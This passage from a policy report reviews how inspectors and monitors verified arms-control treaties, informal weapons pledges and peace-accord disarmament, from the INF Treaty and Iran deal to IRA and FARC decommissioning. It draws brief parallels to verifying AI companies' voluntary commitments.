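Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had fired the missile to a range of more than 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for tests of some other missiles, and less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test therefore looked innocent on its own, he said. Russia replied that the missile could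 not fly 500 km and accused the United States of breaches. NATO accepted the American account, but outsiders could not check it because most of the evidence stayed secret. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

Inspectors probably would not have caught the violation even if inspections had continued. They could visit only sites on an agreed list, and the factory whose gate they had watched made ballistic missiles.

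The START treaties limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. START I took effect in 1994, and each side had cut to 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, by the deadline in December 2001. New START took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, a limit both had met by February 2018. Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads are on each missile. So inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, received a declaration of how many warheads each missile carried, and picked one missile to check. The hosts opened the missile's nose, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

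Each side could make ten such visits a year. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors choose missiles at random, they have about a 66% chance of inspecting at least one of the 40 in a year, and about an 88% chance over two years. A country that overloaded only one missile would almost certainly escape detection, but it would gain very little.

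Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The US State Department reported in January 2025 that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might at times have exceeded it slightly. American satellites were still working, but no inspectors were checking how many warheads the missiles carried. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the question unresolved.

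### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972. Within about two years, it set up a secret weapons programme behind a civilian agency called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States did not believe them, but some respected Western scientists found the story plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. In 1989 Vladimir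 Pasechnik, who ran one of the laboratories, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

Inspectors alone might not have uncovered Biopreparat. Much of the equipment for growing anthrax also makes vaccines, and the Soviet Union would have written its own declaration. Iraq hid a smaller biological programme for four years from UNSCOM, which could go anywhere. But inspectors could have tested the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Local pathologists had kept tissue from the victims, and it later showed that they had inhaled the anthrax. An inspector with the right to visit the city that year and request those samples might have settled the question in weeks, rather than in the 1990s.

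### Does the pattern hold?

In these cases, inspectors who had access counted very reliably what governments had declared. None of the governments is known to have kept a declared weapon that inspectors had certified as destroyed. Undeclared weapons mostly came to light late, and through defectors, intelligence agencies, or governments that had decided to disclose them or had just replaced the one that was lying, rather than through inspectors.

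There are exceptions, in which the inspection regime itself exposed a false or incomplete declaration. UNSCOM's calculations of how much bacterial growth medium Iraq had forced the country to admit a secret biological weapons programme before its most important defector left. In 1992, IAEA chemists found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its account of how the plutonium was made. South Korea admitted undeclared nuclear experiments because of a declaration it had to file under a new safeguards agreement. In Syria, inspectors said for over a decade that the country's chemical weapons declaration was wrong, although they could not say where the weapons were.

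In each of these exceptions, the inspectors had a detailed declaration that they could compare with something else. So inspectors can often tell early that an account is false, but they usually need help, or a new government, to find what is missing. Similarly, an AI verifier with only a company's list of models and its chip records could discover that several thousand chips were unaccounted for without learning what anyone had trained on them.

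The record is also biased in two directions. It includes hidden programmes only if someone exposed them, so inspectors may have missed more than anyone knows. But it also omits governments that decided not to cheat because inspectors were coming, so it understates how often inspections worked as a deterrent.

| Case | Promise | Who checked, and how | Confirmed | Missed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
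| South Africa, from 1991 | To have no nuclear weapons and declare all nuclear material | IAEA: old records, measurements, visits to former weapons sites | Declared uranium consistent with past production; weapons programme over | Nothing known | Yes |
| Iraq, before 1991 | To make no nuclear weapons | IAEA: visits to declared sites | Declared reactor fuel all present | A large weapons programme, partly on the same site | No |
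| Iraq, 1991–2003 | To give up its banned weapons, on the Security Council's orders | IAEA and UN inspectors: access anywhere | Most of the past programmes; no revived nuclear programme | Biological weapons until 1995; the full extent of Iraq's secret destruction | Largely, but Iraq lied about it for years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | To destroy all chemical weapons | OPCW: watching destruction, visiting declared plants | 72,304 tonnes destroyed | Weapons that members did not declare | For declared stocks, yes, but late |
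| Syria, 2013–24 | The same | OPCW: watching destruction, testing the declaration | Declared chemicals and 27 facilities destroyed | The location of undeclared bombs, rockets and chemicals, though staff doubted the declaration from 2014 | No; the new government is now destroying what remains |
| INF Treaty | To have no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Each side: inspections until 2001, then intelligence alone | 2,692 missiles eliminated | SS-23s in Eastern Europe; the 9M729 came to light through US intelligence | At first, mostly; later no, according to the United States and NATO |
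| START I and New START | To stay under limits on long-range weapons | Each side: satellites, data exchange, spot checks of missiles | Both sides met the limits on time | Nothing major known; warhead numbers uncertain once inspections stopped | Limits yes, until at least 2020; Russia then blocked inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention (Soviet Union) | To have no biological weapons | Nobody | Nothing | A programme employing tens of thousands | No |

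## Arms pledges made without a binding treaty

Governments have also promised to limit their weapons without a binding treaty, and these promises are the closest parallels to the AI companies' commitments. An international body checked some of the promises, occasionally for years. For others, each government had to take the other's word or rely on its own satellites and spies.

### Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the US State Department told a congressman that the plan "is not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document".

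Iran's nuclear commitments were informal, but the IAEA had a formal mandate to verify them. The UN Security Council asked the agency to do so for as long as the commitments lasted, and the agency's board authorised the work (IAEA 2019). Verification cost about €9.2 million a year, of which €4 million had to come from outside the agency's regular budget. Governments could similarly give a formal mandate to whoever verifies voluntary AI commitments.

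Many of Iran's limits were numbers that inspectors could check. Iran could have at most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, 130 tonnes of heavy water (used in some reactors that are good at making plutonium) and 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The gas could be enriched to at most 3.67% uranium-235. In 2016 Iran's heavy water stock went over the limit twice, each time by less than a tonne. The IAEA reported it both times, and Iran shipped the excess abroad.

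President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the agreement's limits. Iran was still within them in February 2019. The IAEA measured 124.8 tonnes of heavy water that month, and its inspectors had visited every place they needed to see, according to a report quoted in Arms Control Law's *IAEA Continues to Verify Iran’s Compliance with JCPOA* (2019).

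On 8 May 2019, a year to the day after Trump's announcement, Iran declared that it would stop observing some of the limits. It cited two paragraphs of the deal that it said gave it this right, according to IRNA's *IAEA* (2019). The IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019) records that on 1 July the agency verified that Iran had 205.0 kg of uranium, above the 300 kg gas limit, which is equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium. Inspectors had detected a breach of about 1%, which Iran had announced in advance. A week later Iran was enriching beyond 3.67%.

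Iran reached 20% enrichment in January 2021. In February it ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal, and in April it reached 60%. Inspectors could still visit declared sites under Iran's older safeguards agreement, which is binding. They lost most of that access after Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined the attacks. The day before Israel's attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of the safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November, according to the text of an IAEA report printed by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

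By November 2026, after a second war, the only site inspectors had recently visited was the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but inspectors had been unable to check it for seventeen months.

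Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that an inability to verify the material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. It also describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attack began first, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

Critics of the Iran nuclear deal blame its informality for its collapse. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that President Obama made withdrawal easier by not seeking ratification and leaving the deal unsigned. Testimony from FDD (2018), a think tank that opposed the deal, quotes an argument that a later president could abandon it without violating international law. The State Department had expected verification and the threat of renewed sanctions to matter more than legal form, according to a letter excerpted by the blog Ninety Miles From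 Tyranny (2018).

The critics are right that the Iran deal's informality made it easier to leave, but Obama probably could not have got a treaty. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a majority of senators opposed the deal in 2015. A treaty might not have lasted either, since Trump left the binding INF Treaty a year after he left the Iran deal. The informal deal gave Obama strict limits on Iran's programme that he could not have got through the Senate. It gave Iran sanctions relief within six months and the freedom to restart its programme if that relief ended.

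### North Korea

North Korea's dispute with inspectors began under a binding agreement. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion in 1990. The agency's chemists could check the date. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so the decay works as a clock that starts at separation. After t years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed is:

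1 − 2^(−t/14)

After plutonium is separated from spent fuel, about 5% of its plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 within one year and 14% within three. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, but the chemists could not tell how much more.

Inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected North Korea had put nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors record each rod's original position, which destroyed the best evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier.

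The United States and North Korea settled the crisis that October with the Agreed Framework, which Washington treated as a political commitment. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium separation plant at Yongbyon and to stop building two larger reactors, in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon, and the fuel rods stayed in sealed cans.

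North Korea's freeze under the Agreed Framework lasted eight years, and the IAEA could confirm it throughout. The country never finished the reactors it was building, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Some critics nonetheless dismiss the agreement as a fraud.

However, the deal let North Korea put off resolving the question of undeclared plutonium until the new reactors were ready for their main nuclear components, and they never were. Inspectors also monitored only the listed plants. During the freeze, North Korea bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which gave it another route to a bomb.

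American diplomats confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and tested a bomb in 2006. For years it denied having an enrichment programme, then in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

It is not entirely clear whether North Korea's uranium enrichment broke the Agreed Framework. The text did not mention enrichment, but in it North Korea promised to take steps to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned it. The United States and its partners were also far behind schedule on the reactors promised under the deal. OpenAI's August 2026 pause had a similar gap in scope because it covered only some kinds of training.

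An informal agreement helped the United States mainly by saving time, which mattered because North Korea could have turned its fuel rods into bomb material within months. North Korea got oil and direct talks with Washington without first having to account for its past nuclear activities.

### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975, but IAEA inspectors had not discovered that it was buying centrifuges and bomb designs from A. Q. Khan's network. Western intelligence services had discovered the purchases, and in October 2003 they arranged the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

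American and British teams removed Libya's nuclear equipment while the IAEA checked what the country had. By March 2004, less than four months after the announcement, aircraft and a ship had taken almost all the sensitive equipment to the United States. The IAEA spent several more years comparing Libya's account with its own samples and information from other countries, and closed the remaining questions in 2008.

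Libya kept its promise on chemical weapons less fully. That promise became binding when Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. Libya declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and destroyed its unfilled bombs. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. Inspectors learned of the shells because the government had changed, as later happened in Syria.

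Britain and the United States got quick disarmament and possession of the evidence, while Gaddafi got relief from American sanctions and could present disarmament as his own decision. Removing the equipment also made the nuclear promise hard to reverse, because Libya would have had to buy new centrifuges, whereas Iran could restart those it had kept. Deleting a dangerous AI model would be comparable only if the verifier could be sure nobody had kept a copy.

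### Nuclear test moratoria

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and Russia and China say they also observe moratoria. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would make these promises permanent, but it can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia (which revoked its ratification in 2023), according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

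Promises not to test nuclear weapons are not purely voluntary for countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, notes that signatories must not undermine a treaty's purpose, even before it enters into force. The norm against testing has been effective. AP reports that more than 2,000 tests took place before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since.

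The CTBTO's sensors have operated for years even though the treaty is not in force. They detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The CTBTO counted 22 stations that detected the 2006 test, 61 for 2009 and 96 for 2013. The number grew because the organisation had built more stations and the 2013 test was larger. In 2013 the staff sent data to member states before North Korea announced the test, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

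Ground tremors can show that something exploded, but radioactive gas is much better evidence that the explosion was nuclear. Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected xenon-133. After the 2013 test, it took about 55 days for xenon to be detected. No station detected any after the 2009 test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* gives an estimate that North Korea had contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material, but also raises the possibility that it had set off a conventional explosion to look like a nuclear one. That seems unlikely, though North Korea had a reason to bluff.

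The network can detect a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. That is about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield and half the 1,000 tonnes that the network's designers aimed for. The treaty, however, bans nuclear explosions of any size. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the sensors will probably improve but were not designed to detect yields near zero and never will.

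On-site inspections could help fill the gap once the treaty is in force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia.

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a US National Academies study that found nuclear tests below 100 tonnes useful for checking a weapon's safety and developing simple low-yield designs, and tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes useful for improving designs further. Floyd argued to AP that any country developing a bomb would need to test it, and that everyone would know about it. South Africa, however, built six bombs without any confirmed test.

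### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

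The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, another American official gave the test's alleged exact time, and the CTBTO said that its sensors had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so it could not confidently assess their cause from that data alone. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first might have thought that the CTBTO had cleared China.

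Outside experts have not settled the matter either. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: the event was below the network's detection threshold, the CTBTO's analysts missed it, or it did not happen. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that monitors earthquakes and explosions, found a signal pattern that an explosion can produce. But it warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test at the site that day, though China would presumably have tried to hide one from satellites too.

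SWP gives the strongest public argument that there was a test. It reports a State Department estimate that the signal corresponds to about 10 tonnes of TNT. If decoupling in rock weakens the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, then the true yield was:

10 × 20 to 10 × 40 = 200 to 400 tonnes

SWP considers this too large for the conventional explosions used in permitted weapons experiments. It suggests that the second tremor came from the cavity collapsing. Even so, it calls the evidence inconclusive.

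The accusation is plausible but unproven. The explosion could have been as large as 200 tonnes only if China had dug a cavity to muffle it, and the calculation relies on that assumption. The main public evidence for a cavity is the second tremor, but the CTBTO's estimated positions for the two tremors are about 60 km apart. If those positions are accurate, a collapsing cavity could not explain the second tremor, though the estimates for such weak events may be far off.

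The United States may have better evidence. Christopher Yeaw, the official who gave the time, declined to say whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, cites a 2020 US report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from sensors on Chinese territory.

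Countries could do more without waiting for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) to enter into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, which the Association and others first proposed in 2005. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the US test site in Nevada, but both countries declined, according to SWP. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off a conventional explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

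An accusation that nobody can verify could end the moratoria on nuclear testing. In October 2025 Trump cited Russian and Chinese testing when he said the United States would test "on an equal basis". Russia says it will test only if the United States does so first.

The moratoria let governments stop nuclear testing in the 1990s without waiting for 44 countries to ratify the test ban treaty. The United States benefited most, because it had already conducted 1,054 tests, compared with China's 45 by 1996, and has better ways of studying weapons without exploding them. China has been able to demand that others refrain from testing without ratifying the treaty, which would let inspectors into its test site.

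### Tactical weapons, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

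Bush wanted to act quickly because hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were scattered across several of its republics. The START I treaty had taken nine years to negotiate, but by promising first and inviting Gorbachev to follow, Bush could start moving weapons at once. Gorbachev got American nuclear weapons out of much of Europe and off ships near his coasts, and could bring his own weapons home without seeming to surrender them. Neither had to admit foreign inspectors to his warships and warhead stores.

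The withdrawals were quick. By May 1992 the former Soviet tactical weapons outside Russia had been moved into Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. The United States eventually destroyed about 3,000 tactical weapons. Estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 range from about 13,000 to 22,000, while most recent estimates for Russia are between 1,000 and 2,000. If these estimates are even roughly right, the initiatives contributed to one of the largest nuclear reductions in history.

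Nobody can say whether Russia did everything it promised. Yeltsin promised to destroy a third of the tactical weapons for ships and half of those for air defence, but he never said how many there were, so a verifier could not check whether Russia had destroyed the promised share. The initiatives also required no data exchange or inspections, and satellites can't count small warheads inside a bunker.

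In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not kept its promise to eliminate its ground forces' nuclear weapons. Russia replied that it had made the reductions as a goodwill gesture and was not obliged to make them. American officials have repeated the accusation since. Russia now has missile launchers that can fire either nuclear or conventional warheads, so seeing a launcher does not show whether the ground forces still have nuclear weapons. In 2023 Russia said that it had moved some tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus. The last Soviet ones had left the country in 1992.

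Each side could have quickly declared how many weapons it had in September 1991 without delaying anything. It could have sealed the declaration, as can be done with a fingerprint of an AI model, and opened it if the two sides later agreed to inspections.

### New START's limits after the treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump refused, calling the treaty "a badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated", and said he wanted a new one, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). The White House had also said Trump wanted China in the talks.

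Russia said it would observe the limits of the expired New START treaty for as long as the United States did not exceed them, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further offers. Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at their November summit on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), but this is not a limit that anyone can verify.

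The two countries can still check some of the old limits with their own satellites and other intelligence, known as national technical means. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and silos, submarines and bombers are large enough to count from above. The limit of 1,550 warheads is much harder to check. If Russia added one warhead to each of 300 missiles that had room for it, its total would rise by about a fifth of the limit, but the missiles would look the same in a satellite photograph. Under the treaty, inspectors could have opened some of those missiles. The two sides also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons under the treaty.

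Both countries may still be within the limits, since adding warheads takes time and money. But Russia's promise depends on what the United States does, and neither side has to tell the other its numbers. If one government wrongly concludes that the other has exceeded the limits, it may consider itself free to exceed them too. Russia gives up little by making an informal promise, can easily drop it, and can present the United States as the country that refused. Trump has kept his freedom to add weapons, but he has given up the chance to ask for data or inspections in return.

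### Confirmed, unconfirmed and abandoned

Libya kept its nuclear promise, and outsiders confirmed it. Outsiders can't confirm whether Russia made its promised tactical reductions, or whether China's test moratorium and the New START limits have been kept. Inspectors confirmed for years that Iran and North Korea were keeping to their limits, but both countries then abandoned them.

Outsiders could confirm a promise when it had a declared starting point and they had enough access. Whether the promise was legally binding mattered less. Iran's unsigned nuclear deal gave inspectors far more to work with than many treaties do, while China's signature on the test-ban treaty gives them no right to visit the Lop Nur test site. Confirmation also did not make a promise last. The IAEA could report that Iran was within the limits, but it could not make the United States keep its side of the deal.

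| Case | Promise | Who checked, and how | Confirmed | Missed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2015 deal | To limit enrichment, uranium stocks and heavy water | IAEA: measurements, cameras, visits | Limits observed until mid-2019, apart from two small excesses of heavy water; later breaches | No known breach of the main limits; since June 2025, the fate of the enriched uranium | Yes until 2019, then abandoned, a year after the United States left |
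| North Korea, 1994–2002 | To freeze its plutonium programme | IAEA: inspectors on site, seals, cameras | Yongbyon frozen for eight years | Enrichment elsewhere; plutonium made before 1992 | The freeze yes, then abandoned; the wider promise no |
| Libya, from 2003 | To give up nuclear and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles | IAEA, OPCW, American and British teams: removal, samples, records | Nuclear programme ended | Several hundred chemical shells, until 2011 | Nuclear yes; chemical only in part until 2011 |
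| Test moratoria | To conduct no nuclear explosions | CTBTO: worldwide sensors, no inspections | All six declared North Korean tests detected; no large test by the United States, Russia or China since 1996 | Possibly tests below about 500 tonnes | Probably for large tests; unconfirmable for very small ones |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | To withdraw many tactical weapons and destroy some of them | No third party; each side's own intelligence | Large withdrawals on both sides | How many weapons Russia had, destroyed and kept | United States, apparently yes; Russia, disputed |
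| New START's limits, from February 2026 | Russia: to stay within them if the United States does | No third party; satellites and other intelligence | Roughly, the number of missiles and bombers | The number of warheads on each missile | Possibly, but unconfirmable |

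## Peace agreements with outside monitors

Governments and rebels who agree to end a war usually promise to do much more than give up weapons. They may promise to separate their forces, free prisoners, hold elections, change laws and redistribute land. Armed groups generally can't join treaties, so their promises, like an AI company's, often depend on something other than international law.

Outside monitors check these promises in different ways:

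- For a separation of forces, they patrol an agreed line or zone and look for soldiers and heavy guns that should have left.
- For a surrender of weapons, they register each weapon, lock it up and later watch someone destroy it.
- For a release of prisoners, they compare a list of names with the people who have walked free. The two sides often disagree about who belongs on the list.
- For political and legal reforms, they read new laws and then try to find out whether anything has changed.

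### Why weapons are easier to confirm than reforms

A monitor can record a rifle's serial number and watch a worker cut the rifle in half. The rifle will never work again, so nobody has to come back next year to check. A commander who wants to disarm can also order it done within weeks.

Colombia's 2016 peace accord promised three million hectares of land for landless farmers and others. A monitor can confirm a law creating a land fund on the day it passes. It takes much longer to find out whether the state has acquired the land, whether the new owners' titles would survive a court case, and whether an armed group has since driven the owners away. Several governments will hold office before the work is finished, and any of them may lose interest.

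So reforms are harder to carry out as well as harder to verify, and a low completion rate may reflect either difficulty. Weapons are also only partly easy to verify. Monitors can be nearly certain about the rifles in front of them but, like nuclear inspectors, they are much less sure about what has been hidden.

### Northern Ireland's secret inventory

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 largely ended a thirty-year conflict between republicans, who want Northern Ireland to join the Irish Republic, and unionists, who want it to stay in the United Kingdom. Both communities had illegal armed groups, and the Provisional IRA, a republican group, was the most heavily armed. The British and Irish governments had set up an international commission in 1997 to oversee disarmament. Its members in 2005 were the Canadian general John de Chastelain, a Finnish brigadier and an American diplomat. The commission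 could confirm that a group had destroyed its weapons but couldn't force it to.

The IRA gave up arms on four occasions between 2001 and 2005, according to CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, a list from Ulster University's archive on the conflict. The last took nine days in September 2005. *Decommissioning of IRA Weapons* (Nieminen, de Chastelain and Sens, 2005) reported that the commissioners watched the IRA put its weapons "beyond use" and made an inventory. They then compared the inventory with estimates of the IRA's arsenal that British and Irish security forces had given them in 2004. The inventory was consistent with the estimates, and the commissioners concluded that they had seen the IRA's entire arsenal.

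That comparison was their main evidence, apart from the IRA's word, that the disarmament was complete. It was reasonable evidence because the two countries' estimates agreed. But the countries probably shared intelligence, so they could have made the same mistake, and The Independent reported that no one knew exactly how many weapons the IRA had held.

The public could not repeat the comparison because the commission kept the inventory secret. The IRA had cooperated only on condition that the amounts stayed secret, according to Republican News' *Weapons and security bodies are decommissioned* (2011). Published lists and photographs would have looked like proof of surrender, and some unionists wanted them for that reason. In 2004 Ian Paisley, who led the largest unionist party, said the IRA should wear "sackcloth and ashes".

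Secrecy had already derailed one plan to restore Northern Ireland's power-sharing government. In October 2003 the IRA destroyed weapons as part of that plan. David Trimble, then the leading unionist, demanded more detail about what the IRA had destroyed, but the commission could not give it, and the plan collapsed (Rowan, *Impossible Peace 2*).

In 2005 the Methodist minister Harold Good and the Catholic priest Alec Reid also watched the IRA's arms being decommissioned, so people in Northern Ireland did not have to rely only on the three foreign commissioners. In *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid* (2005), they said they had followed the process "minute by minute" and that beyond any shadow of doubt the IRA's arms were gone. They could reliably confirm what the commissioners had seen and destroyed, but their statement went further than that, because they could not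 know what the IRA might have kept elsewhere.

It was also unclear who had chosen the clergymen. They said that the IRA had not appointed them and that someone "intimately involved in the work for peace" had approached each of them. In *Statement by Ian Paisley*, Paisley (2005) replied that neither the government nor the commission had appointed them and that they had arrived in the IRA's company. He also complained that the commissioners would not tell him whether their latest list of weapons was longer or shorter than an earlier one. In a statement archived by CAIN (2005), the rival Ulster Unionists accepted the clergymen's honesty but still called an inventory essential. Aaro Suonio, an official at the commission, later said it had "just trust and testimony" to offer the sceptics.

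Four months later a second monitoring body, the Independent Monitoring Commission (IMC), contradicted the first. The two governments had set up the IMC in 2004 to report on armed groups' activities. In its February report, the IMC (2006) said it had received reports that the IRA had not handed over all its weapons. The disarmament commission had heard the same from security sources in Northern Ireland and had rechecked its finding. The Irish police said their sources did not support the claim, and the IRA denied it. Moriarty and Keenan report in *De Chastelain disagrees with IMC on republican weapons* that the disarmament commission therefore kept to its conclusion "in the absence of evidence to the contrary".

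The monitoring body largely resolved the disagreement that April. It judged that local members had kept some weapons against their leaders' orders, that the amount was not significant compared with what the IRA had destroyed, and that the leaders had only ever claimed to have given up the arms "under its control". The disarmament commission therefore probably overstated slightly when it claimed to have seen the whole arsenal, but it was right about the most important question, whether the IRA was giving up its war.

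The Peace Accords Matrix, a research project at the University of Notre Dame, says the disarmament commission failed to gain unionists' trust. Yet in May 2007 Paisley entered government with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, still without having seen a list. By then Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, had agreed to support the police, and the monitoring body had been reporting on the IRA's conduct for three years.

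The Independent Monitoring Commission (2011) credits its influence partly to its persistence. It had to report every six months, and neither it nor the governments could postpone a report. It published its standards in advance and used graded words such as "convinced", "satisfied" and "believed" to show how sure it was. It also promised sources complete confidentiality, which courts upheld. By its own account, many observers think power-sharing could not have returned in 2007 without its reports, though it admits that it can't fully separate its contribution from others'.

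It also checked whether the British government kept its commitments. Between 2004 and 2007 the number of British troops in Northern Ireland fell from about 14,100 to 4,275, below the agreed ceiling of 5,000, and the number of bases fell from 24 to 13. The army gave the monitors maps of its bases and watchtowers to publish. The government could be this open because reducing its garrison did not look like surrender.

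The main loyalist paramilitaries, on the unionist side, disarmed in 2009 and 2010. The disarmament commission's final report in 2011 still did not list the weapons, and First Minister Peter Robinson criticised the omission, according to 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published*. The US State Department now holds the records. An AI company might similarly accept an auditor only if the details stay secret. Northern Ireland's experience suggests that this can work, but the auditor needs something other than the company's word to compare its findings with, and someone needs to keep checking afterward.

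### Colombia's rifles and land

Colombia's government and its largest rebel group, the FARC, signed a peace accord in November 2016 after half a century of war. Roughly 7,000 fighters gathered in 26 camps, where unarmed UN observers registered their weapons and locked them in containers. By June 2017 the observers had stored 7,132 weapons, which the United Nations' *Colombia* described as every registered weapon except those used to guard the camps.

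The final total in September 2017 was 8,994 weapons, according to the United Nations Mission in Colombia's *The UN Mission finalizes activities of neutralization of the FARC-EP armament* (2017). It included 6,177 assault rifles, 1,817 pistols and 268 mortars. The total rose because the camp guards gave up their weapons and the mission emptied caches hidden in the countryside. The mission learned of 1,027 caches, cleared 750 and gave the government its information about the other 277. The Colombian security forces had separately seized 351 caches containing 599 weapons.

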